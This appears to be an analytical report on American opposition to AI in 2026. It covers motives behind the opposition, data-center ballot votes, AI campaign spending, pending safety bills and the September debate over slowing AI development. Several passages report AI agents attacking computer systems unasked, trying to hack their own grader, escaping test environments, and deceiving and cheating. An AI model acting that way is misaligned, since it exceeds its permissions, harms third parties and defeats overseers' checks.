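Hanson's evidence comes from conversations with people who follow the debate closely, including David Duvenaud, later a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, Hanson notes that people who feel most partial to humans also tend to expect AIs to be more selfish, more deceptive and better at joining forces in a revolt. Because these are separate questions, he thinks it would be puzzling for the answers to be correlated unless partiality influenced them.

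However, people who worry about one aspect of AI tend to worry about others too. When Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 concerns, a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in their answers. Someone could worry about AI and plagiarism without seeing AI as an alien tribe. A general dislike of AI, or a tendency to worry about everything, could produce the correlations that Hanson noticed.

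People can also fear a stranger without being prejudiced. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith grants that concern about AI risk is a fear of "some sort of uncontrolled other", but questions whether this is always the bad kind of othering. Prejudice usually means ignoring what one could find out about someone. Nobody can yet find out what a superintelligent system would want, so it may be sensible to hesitate before giving it power.

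### Familiar arrangements and doubtful promises

People may also prefer the present because they are used to it. In the reasonable version of this preference, which Hanson says may be worth considering, we like where we are and can't tell where change will lead, so perhaps we should stop. In the less reasonable version, people reject a future they would have been happy to be born into.

In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a "reversal test," which involves asking people who object to having less of something whether they would like more of it. Most people who reject a world without work would presumably also reject a return to the 60-hour weeks of the nineteenth century, so they have to explain why today's amount is about right. They may have a good answer, such as that some work gives life structure but too much leaves no time for anything else. It would be more revealing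 to ask them whether a country where machines have done all the work for 50 years should bring jobs back.

Others may be rejecting the companies. Among Americans, 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and they may take "a world run by AI" to mean a world run by those leaders. In a separate survey by Anthropic, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Yet 39% of the adults in Rainie and Anderson's report expected technology companies to be extremely or very effective at helping people adapt to AI. Fewer expected this of universities (34%) or employers (27%). Many Americans seem to doubt the companies' motives, or their right to decide for everyone, more than their competence.

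The future in question is also remote from anything people know. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that survey results on AI depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question, probably most of all when respondents have to invent the details. The 64% and 36% who chose between the two statements about purpose add up to 100%, although many of them can hardly have had a settled view. Among people who already use chatbots, only 7% often feel obsolete when they think about AI and 5% often feel useless. But these people still have something to do, so they could feel useful now and be right to expect that to change.

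People may also judge the automation of most jobs differently from the automation of any one job. Simon Friis and James Riley collected 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations for a study described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. They wanted to separate objections about performance, which fade as AI improves, from objections of principle, which don't. Support for automation rose a great deal when they described an AI that did the job better and more cheaply, though people still objected to automating some occupations, such as caring for people. Someone could consistently accept automation for most jobs one at a time and still reject a world in which all of those jobs are gone. But people who hadn't added up the consequences of their answers would probably respond the same way.

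### Experiments that could separate these motives

These explanations predict that different changes to the future would make it acceptable. A researcher could describe a safe and prosperous world run by AI to all participants, then randomly assign them to groups and add one feature to each group's description.

| If people mainly object to | Opposition should fall most when the researcher adds |
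|---|---|
| Losing their income | A payment that no government can cut |
| Losing control | A power for citizens to overrule AI systems or switch them off |
| Losing their usefulness | Important work that only people can do |
| An unfamiliar kind of mind | Rulers that are more like humans |
| Change itself | The information that society has worked this way for 50 years |
| AI companies | Public ownership of the same systems |

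Hanson gives a good example for the row about unfamiliar minds in Quillette. He expects people to copy human brains into computers one day, and thinks the copies would calm many fears about AI in anyone who regards the copies as human. If respondents were happy to be ruled by such copies but not by an AI, that would strongly support Hanson's view. If they objected just as much to the copies, or to an unelected council of ordinary human experts, they would be objecting to being ruled by anyone they can't remove.

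Separating what people expect from what they want would also help. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), an experiment on human-like descriptions of AI, asks respondents whether AI will be as good as human doctors in 10 to 20 years and, separately, whether they would still want a human doctor. People who say yes to both can't be objecting to the quality of the treatment. A pollster could ask the same two questions about government. Blue Rose's 68% probably includes some people who think AI would decide badly and others who want humans to decide even if AI would do it better. Only the second group would still object if AI proved to be good at deciding.

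### Is loss of agency a fourth motive?

Much of the fear of losing agency fits within the three usual explanations. A permanent loss of human control counts as an existential risk even if it happens peacefully, and Kulveit and colleagues call their scenario an existential catastrophe. Someone who expects a few companies or officials to end up with all the power is worried about distribution.

Wanting to be useful is different from wanting status, because status is relative. If AI made everyone's skills worthless at the same time, a surgeon might lose rank, but someone in the middle would have nobody new above them except the machines. That person could still feel that their life had lost its point. Concern about status wouldn't explain that feeling, and if the person were safe and well off, concerns about distribution and existential risk wouldn't either.

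Whether the wish for control is a separate motive depends on why people want it. Some may value control only because it protects their income and safety. Others may want people to run their own affairs even if they run them worse. Offering a guarantee of comfort in exchange for control would not reliably tell these groups apart. The second group would refuse it, but so would cautious people in the first, because without leverage nobody could force the government to keep its promise.

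A researcher could avoid this problem by asking people to compare two imaginary countries whose 200-year histories are already over. In one, AI made all the major decisions and everyone lived a long and comfortable life. In the other, people made the decisions and were somewhat poorer. Respondents would not have to worry that a promise might be broken, so anyone who would rather have lived in the second country must value something other than comfort and security, most likely self-government.

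Until someone runs such a study, it seems reasonable to count agency as a possible fourth motive that overlaps heavily with the others. The worry is common. In the ABC News poll, almost as many respondents saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI as saw a high risk to jobs. But nobody has shown that this worry drives opposition.

If some people object to AI making decisions for them, apart from any concern about safety or income, neither safety tests nor a basic income would satisfy them. They might accept very capable AI that advises people but never decides for them. The competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe gives reason to doubt that such a limit would last.

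## What do votes, bills and alliances show about motives?

Americans who voted against data centers in November 2026 mostly worried about local costs, such as higher electricity bills, while the strongest AI bills before Congress deal mainly with catastrophe. These facts are compatible, because a town can't vote on superintelligence and an AI safety bill isn't a natural place to address electricity prices. Votes have consequences that poll answers don't, but they still depend heavily on which choices people have.

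### The votes on data centers

On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents of data centers won 40 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026) gives the details behind this table.

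| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Passed |
| Partial ban | 12 | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Passed |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Passed |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Passed |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Defeated |
| Rezoning or another step towards a data center | 6 | Defeated |
| Extra review of certain developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Defeated |

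Harwood was the exception. Its voters rejected a rule that would have required extra review of certain developments, including data centers, though that isn't quite a vote for a data center. Opponents had also won all six local votes held before November.

Voters worry about data centers' water and electricity demand, land use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and strain on the local grid, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). They also want local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). Residents could make nearly all of these complaints about other industrial sites, such as an aluminum smelter.

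Some of the measures would also apply to other large industrial projects, such as smelters. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for any development that takes up over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or needs over half a million gallons of water daily. In Perry, Ohio, developers of very large data centers who want certain tax incentives must give the community financial guarantees. That is a sensible demand from people who fear paying for someone else's project, but it would not address the risk of an AI system escaping human control.

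A data center ban in one town also does little to slow AI, because companies can build elsewhere. People in the AI industry have told the journalist Jasmine Sun this, and in *AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news, April 2026) she says they are probably right but thinks they have missed why people object. Most people know nobody who works on AI and have no say in how it develops, so they use whatever leverage they can find, and a data center may be the only part of the industry that needs their permission.

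If Sun is right, some people voted against data centers partly to stop AI. The results can't show how many, because people who object to noise and people who fear superintelligence cast the same vote. A researcher could ask people in these towns about a refrigerated warehouse that is just as large and loud and uses as much water. If they would reject the warehouse by a similar margin, AI has little to do with their opposition. The Politico poll on local data centers is weak evidence that costs aren't the only reason for opposition, because only 37% supported one even before the question mentioned a higher energy bill. But respondents may well have assumed that their bills would rise anyway.

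Promising jobs doesn't seem to reduce opposition much. Sun describes a planning meeting where people booed Ron Gibson, an Indiana councilman, after he said a data center would create 300 jobs over three years. Someone later fired 13 shots at Gibson's home and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". But one meeting is weak evidence, and the jobs wouldn't compensate residents who didn't get one.

The places that voted are not a random sample of American towns. Ohio alone had 21 of the measures, and a question about data centers is most likely to reach the ballot where people are already fighting over one. Still, opposition extends well beyond those places. Trapnell cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. In exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), large majorities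 of midterm voters opposed building data centers in their own community.

### How much AI weighed with voters

Few midterm voters can have considered AI the most important issue. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about 4 in 10 named the economy and about 3 in 10 the state of democracy, which leaves roughly 3 in 10 for immigration, healthcare, AI and everything else. These figures fit Jain's early-summer finding that 6% of registered voters put AI among their top two issues.

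Some voters who answered "the economy" could be unhappy about AI. A voter who blames a data center for a higher electricity bill would probably give that answer, as would one who expects AI to take their job. But most voters told AP they were concerned about the cost of gas and groceries, which has little to do with AI.

Data center opponents can win 40 of 41 ballot measures even when the issue is a low priority for most voters. A ballot measure asks about one issue on its own, so a voter who mildly dislikes data centers counts as much as one who thinks about little else. In a race between candidates, the same dislike competes with concerns about prices and with party loyalty. Some people did care a great deal, since several of the measures were citizens' initiatives, which residents get onto the ballot by collecting signatures.

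Sun wrote in April that AI was gaining salience faster than any other issue among American voters. An issue can gain salience quickly and still matter little in an election, for example if the share of people who name it as the most important issue triples from 1% to 3%.

### Campaign money and the races it tested

The AI industry paid for much of the campaign spending on both sides. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

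AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts total giving by AI companies and their leading figures at over $180 million. This figure is larger at least partly because it counts donations, including those to groups that don't disclose their donors, and not just what the super PACs had spent on particular seats.

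The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result shouldn't be counted as a vote against regulation.

After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculates that they spent $50.7 million on primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become. This is plausible, since a group that expects voters to like its cause has good reason to spend where a few votes could decide the result. However, a lobbyist might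 also choose safe seats to win the gratitude of people certain to be in Congress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan.

Two Senate races came closer to testing AI as an issue. In South Carolina, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown focused his campaign on data centers, called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers", and also won.

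Both losers were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. Democrats had gained a net 262 state legislative seats within two days of the election, according to Bonatesta. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports that most voters seemed exhausted by the president. Stan also cites a tally of the closest races, where most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. If voters were mainly punishing allies of the AI industry, the Republicans whom Public First supported should have done noticeably better.

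A fairer test would compare Ohio towns that had a data-center measure with similar towns that did not. If Brown outperformed earlier Democratic candidates by more in the towns with a measure, the issue probably helped him. Even then, the benefit would come from opposition to data centers, not necessarily from fear of advanced AI.

Politicians can also see an electoral opportunity in opposing AI, whatever they believe about it. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports Newsweek's scores for members of Congress, from 1 for an AI skeptic to 5 for a booster. On data centers, Democrats averaged 1.97 and Republicans 3.64. Yet 54% of Republicans in Annenberg's summer survey opposed a new data center in their area. Republican politicians seem to be further from their own voters on this issue than Democratic politicians are, which gives a Democrat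 running in a conservative state a strong reason to raise it.

### AI populism

Sun calls the wider attitude AI populism, a worldview in which people see AI as "an elite political project to be resisted", and not only as a normal technology. Largely regardless of whether they find ChatGPT useful, AI populists think that out-of-touch billionaires are pushing AI onto an unwilling public to lay people off and watch them more closely.

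AI populism is mostly a distributional complaint, but it is more about power than pay. It could explain why frequent AI users in Annenberg's survey opposed local data centers almost as much as non-users did. If people judged AI by what it did for them, frequent users should have been much more welcoming. But both groups would hear the same generator noise, which could also explain the finding without AI populism.

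The technology writer Brian Merchant thinks the label "AI populism" is unnecessary. Precariat Musings' *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* quotes him as saying that most people see AI as an extension of an already unfair economy, so AI populism is really just populism. If he is right, people who trust business and political leaders should be fairly relaxed about AI, and a reform that made the economy fairer should reduce opposition even if AI developed at the same speed. If opposition stayed high among people who trust those leaders, something about AI itself would have to explain it.

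Precariat Musings agrees with Merchant and recommends shorter working weeks, taxes on AI profits and partial public ownership of AI companies. The essay argues that people in China are more cheerful about AI because their leaders have delivered rising living standards for decades. South Koreans' low concern also fits that explanation. But most of Blue Rose's respondents rejected a world without work even when asked to assume that the gains would be shared. Sharing the gains may therefore not be enough, unless respondents didn't believe it would happen.

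A less sympathetic essay in City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, argues that AI's opponents share a belief that the industry takes more than it gives, and that they notice concrete harms more easily than benefits spread over millions of people. As an example of how such harms can be exaggerated, it cites the journalist Karen Hao, who had to correct a claim about a data center in Chile because the documents behind the claim misreported the center's water use by a factor of 1,000. But the essay concedes that the strain on the electricity grid, which worried many of the November voters, is real.

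The same person can also feel both populist anger and fear of extinction. In April, a 20-year-old man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Sun reports that the man had joined an online group for supporters of a pause and written about existential risk, but had also called AI executives sociopaths who were "almost nothing like you". Sun doesn't claim to know exactly what motivated him. The man's writing expresses both anger and fear, and it would be arbitrary to pick one as the explanation.

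### What Sanders and Bannon agree on

On 15 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, and Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist, appeared at the same Washington summit on AI (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). According to *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026), both think that unchecked AI is dangerous and that Washington is acting too slowly.

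Sanders's complaint is largely about distribution. He called for a halt to data-center construction so that the benefits of AI would reach everyone and not only "the wealthiest people on Earth". But he also wants to ban superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Someone who objected only to inequality could let companies build it and tax the owners. So Sanders either fears the technology itself or doubts that any government could tax the people who controlled it.

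Bannon calls AI the "defining issue" of the future, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Steve Bannon sides with progressive Democrats in battle over AI data centers*. In 2025 he told Axios that AI would wipe out entry-level office jobs for people under 30, and later that year he signed the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence. His stated reasons are therefore closer to Sanders's than their politics would suggest, though the two still disagree about immigration and much else.

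Stated reasons are weak evidence of a politician's motives. Sun observes that "because AI" has become a justification for whatever people already wanted, much as "because China" was before. Sanders uses AI as a new argument for a tax on billionaires and for government health insurance. Bannon's position is perhaps a little more informative, because it puts him at odds with a president he has long supported. But it may also appeal to his audience, so it is unclear how much he loses by taking it.

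The allies agree more on restraining companies than on who should restrain them. Sanders's moratorium would stop data centers everywhere. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed letting each community veto them, which would still allow them in towns that want them. Someone worried about noise should be content with DeSantis's version. Someone who wants to slow AI down has reason to prefer Sanders's, since local vetoes would mostly change where companies build data centers.

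Organizations have agreed on more detail. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders with other groups, including the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the progressive Demand Progress Action, Consumer Reports and several AI safety groups. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stronger laws. They said that advanced AI poses catastrophic and "plausibly existential" risks. They didn't ask for a pause, a tax or protection for jobs, which is probably why so many of them could sign the letter.

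### What the bills in Congress would prevent

By early December, three serious proposals to regulate the most capable AI systems were before Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table adds the AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower bill from July (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

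| Bill | Sponsors | Distinctive provision | Main harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Two House Democrats and one Republican | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and possible limits on the pace of development | Catastrophe, and damage to third parties |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Approval before a company can release an advanced model | Catastrophe and loss of control |
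| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Independent evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Catastrophe |
| AI Kill Switch Act | One House Democrat and one Republican | Developers must be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems | Catastrophe |

None of these provisions protects jobs or distributes the gains from AI. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A hospital could seek damages if an AI agent hacked it, but a bookkeeper who lost their job to AI could not, because the AI would be doing what its developer intended.

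Concentrated power gets a little more attention. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, complains that AI companies write their own rules and argues that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). But the bill would move some of that power to the Commerce Secretary without breaking up any company, so it would not reassure people who distrust the government as much as they distrust AI companies.

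The sponsors mostly give safety as their reason. Jacobs mentions models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, says he has heard for years about the existential threat to humankind, though he also mentions economic disruption. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes the Republican sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act, who wanted to protect Americans from catastrophic risk while keeping the United States in the lead.

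These bills address hacking, which was the most common worry in the October Ipsos poll. A safety test that catches a model capable of escaping its developers should also catch one that can hack into a bank. The priorities of members of Congress may therefore be closer to the public's than they first seem, even though almost twice as many people in the poll saw a high risk to jobs as saw a high risk of extinction.

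Congress may still care about jobs even if a bill on the safety of frontier models doesn't mention them. Members who worry about unemployment would be more likely to propose changes to tax or labor law.

Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with the pace of AI, which most Americans consider too fast. It would let the regulator require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

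A politician risks little by introducing a bill that is unlikely to pass. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Senators told Stanciuc's outlet the same month that three Senate proposals, including Sanders's ban, were not moving either. Floor votes would reveal more about motives, especially if members had to choose between regulating AI and something else their supporters wanted.

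### A forecast of moral backlash

In May 2023, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller predicted that people might come to see AI as evil and treat everyone involved in it accordingly. He proposed three main triggers: unemployment, especially among educated professionals with the time and skills to organize; sexual uses of AI, such as customized pornography; and violence by criminals or terrorists using AI. The resulting stigma could cut companies off from talent, money and suppliers, and make strict laws easier to pass. The forecast covers the period up to 2043, so it is too early to judge.

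Miller expected unemployment from AI to provoke a backlash within 5 to 20 years. The backlash came, and sooner than he thought likely. By late 2026, employers had attributed few layoffs to AI, yet most Americans already expected it to reduce employment. Expected job losses seem to have caused much of the backlash that Miller thought actual losses would cause.

Miller's triggers fit the political evidence less well. Voters turned out over data centers, which are not among his triggers. Local residents are now denying companies land and electricity, which resembles the loss of suppliers he foresaw, but he expected suppliers to refuse out of moral disgust, and most of these residents cite bills, water and noise. Miller also imagined outrage at attacks carried out with AI, and expected the movement against AI to be peaceful. The movement has been mostly peaceful, but people have also attacked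 the homes of an AI executive and a councilman.

There is little sign so far of the stigma Miller predicted. He thought AI researchers could become outcasts whom landlords and friends would avoid, and that investors would flee. In September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Ordinary people use AI more each year, including many who say they dislike it, and people don't usually keep using something they consider evil. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, an essay in favor of more resistance, complains that the public's nervousness hasn't become widespread, focused opposition, and that people go on "gobbling the candy-flavored poison".

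## Is the pause debate a contest over who controls AI's gains in capability?

Some of the people who most want AI development to slow down run companies that a slowdown would restrain. Those companies could also profit from a slowdown, for example by keeping a lead that rivals would otherwise erase. Critics therefore suspect that the dispute is really about which companies and countries will control the most capable systems. Many borrow a theory that an economist developed from laws on alcohol sales.

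### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle used American bans on Sunday alcohol sales to explain why some regulations last. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day each week. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to keep the law, which helped the bootleggers without the two groups having to cooperate.

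Something similar happened with coal in the late 1970s, when Congress in effect made new power plants install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulfur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, while producers of high-sulfur coal in the eastern United States wanted to stop power companies from switching to cleaner western coal, and the rule removed most of the reason to switch.

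The investor Marc Andreessen applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. To him, the Baptists were people who sincerely believed that AI could destroy humanity. The bootleggers were AI executives who would make more money if regulation protected a few approved companies from start-ups and from models that anyone can download. Andreessen expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought the big banks had after the 2008 financial crisis, when reforms meant to restrain them left them larger.

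The theory doesn't show that the Baptists are wrong, because scrubbers clean smoke no matter who profits from them. People can also profit from the absence of a rule. Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups, is a major donor to the campaign for light regulation.

The theory is more useful as a prediction that companies acting as bootleggers will ask for rules that cost their competitors more than themselves. If they get rules that serve their own interests, the result is regulatory capture. So the specific rules a company asks for are better evidence of whether it is acting as a bootlegger than the fact that it asks for regulation.

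### The dispute of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company's chief executive called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei worried that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

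Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what the others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law prevented such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei said none of this meant halting training or technical progress.

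He also explained why he had seen little point in a pause in 2023. Models then were too weak to show how a dangerous system might misbehave, so studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do deceive and cheat, so researchers could learn a lot from an extra year or two with them.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk were among those who responded favorably.

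By the next day, David Sacks, a technology investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, was questioning whether the companies' motives were altruistic. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to and to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Sacks opposed a system of government approvals and wanted to discipline AI companies through product liability, which would let people harmed by AI sue.

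Trump objected to a slowdown because of China. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he did not want to give up the American lead, and he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* quotes him as saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". Chinese critics called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", fearing that it was meant to hold China back.

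On 15 September, Amodei repeated his call for slower development at a conference in San Francisco, where Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the opposite advice: "Run as fast as you can" (Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026)). Nvidia would sell more chips in a faster race, so if self-interest discredits Amodei's position, it discredits Huang's too. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes Trump's allies as dismissing the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving, but nearly everyone in this argument had a financial or political stake.

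Two days later, Karpf (2026) accepted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei believes what he says, but asked why the head of an AI company should decide how fast the industry moves. He thinks Amodei supports regulation only when it gives Anthropic an advantage, such as a rule requiring every company to adopt tests that Anthropic already runs. Karpf would prefer the government to use its existing powers more aggressively, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could hold AI companies liable for harm.

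Karpf also points out that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". This counts against the idea that safety always comes first at Anthropic, but it is weak evidence that his fear is insincere. People who believe that a careful company makes the race safer also have a reason to want that company to be rich.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics who call warnings about AI marketing argue that a company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. When Amodei published an earlier essay on the dangers in January 2026, Quartz wrote that it also read as "a positioning statement". *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, a newsletter response to that essay, rejects the suspicion that Amodei stokes fear to protect his market position. It portrays him as someone close to the technology who feels obliged to describe what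 is coming.

Marketing can't be the whole explanation, because people with no AI product to sell gave similar warnings long before Anthropic existed. The warnings would also be odd advertising, because businesses can find out how capable a model is by trying it, and few want to hear that it might attack somebody else's computers. Yet Amodei wrote in his September essay that incidents like OpenAI's, though less severe, had happened at Anthropic too.

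Some of the January essay is hard to read as promotion. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei named AI companies themselves as a source of danger because they control large data centers, have the greatest expertise, and can influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. A cynic could reply that this admission is also good for business because it makes the company look trustworthy. But if warnings and admissions both count as marketing, nothing an executive says could be evidence against the claim that such statements are promotion.

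Because the president has already refused regulation, Anthropic could also get credit for acting responsibly without ever having to obey the rules it proposed. Critics made related charges against *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by AI company employees. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists regulatory capture and virtue signaling among them, and notes that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could in theory stop themselves.

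### Why a leader might refuse to slow down alone

Some invented numbers help to show why a company might want everyone to slow down but not do so by itself. Suppose that the leading company's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability and improves by 10 points a month. A follower is at 80 but improves by 12 points a month, perhaps because copying is easier than inventing. The follower catches up after

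gap ÷ (follower's monthly gain − leader's monthly gain) = 20 ÷ (12 − 10) = 10 months.

| Who slows down | Leader's monthly gain | Follower's monthly gain | What happens to the 20-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 12 | Closes in 10 months |
| Only the leader, to half speed | 5 | 12 | Closes in 2.9 months |
| Both, to half speed | 5 | 6 | Closes in 20 months |
| Both stop completely | 0 | 0 | Stays at 20 points |
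| Only the follower, to half speed | 10 | 6 | Grows to 60 points in 10 months |

Who benefits from a rule that slows or stops AI development depends on which companies it binds. If only the leader slows down, it loses its lead about seven months sooner than it would in an unrestricted race. If both companies slow to half speed, the leader stays ahead for twice as long, and if both stop, it stays ahead until they start again.

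A selfish leader in the AI race would call for a joint slowdown and refuse to slow down alone. A leader who was frightened of AI and thought the follower was less careful would do the same, which makes motives hard to judge. Amodei is open about the commercial side in his September essay, which says that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

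The July signatories can also use this example to answer the complaint that their employers could simply stop. *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 signatures, says that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down on its own. A proposal that Fudan University describes would deal with this by having well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop together, and only if they could verify that the others had stopped.

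### Entry costs, hidden models and rival states

Many regulations cost a company roughly the same whatever its size. Suppose an audit regime costs each company $100 million a year. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.2% of it on audits, while a start-up with revenue of $200 million would spend half. This is the usual way regulation protects large companies, and it is what Andreessen feared.

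The danger of regulatory capture is smaller if the rules apply only to the most capable systems. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly argued for fewer hurdles for small AI companies outside the frontier. A start-up that uses AI to read X-rays would then have little to fear. But a start-up trying to overtake Anthropic would have to pay for audits just as it became a serious competitor, so exempting small companies doesn't fully answer the charge of regulatory capture.

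Other proposals would slow the leader more. In his November essay, Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to help build later ones. A follower whose new model only matched what the leader already had might not need to wait. If the rule reduced the leader's monthly gain from 10 points to 9 and left the follower's at 12, the follower would catch up in 6.7 months instead of 10. The rule would therefore be a poor choice for a company that wanted to protect its lead, unless the company expected regulators to apply it to everybody.

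A rule's effect also depends on whether it covers models that the public never sees. Suppose the government stopped companies from releasing stronger models but still let them use those models internally. If the leader's unreleased model raised its progress from 10 points a month to 13, the leader would move further ahead and the follower would never catch up, even though the public would see a pause. Anyone who worries about concentrated power should therefore care more about how companies use their models internally than about when they release them.

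The same reasoning applies to countries. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a long American pause could use up the lead. His plan seeks a safety agreement with China but keeps American limits on exports to China, including advanced chips. The agreement would slow both countries, but the export limits would slow only China, so Chinese critics can see rivalry in the plan without misreading it.

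How much the lead matters is less clear than either Trump or Amodei suggests. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, he asks, why assume that the United States would still control it? Winning the race would gain the country little if it couldn't control what it had built.

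### What Anthropic gave up

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he also said the company would extend it if necessary.

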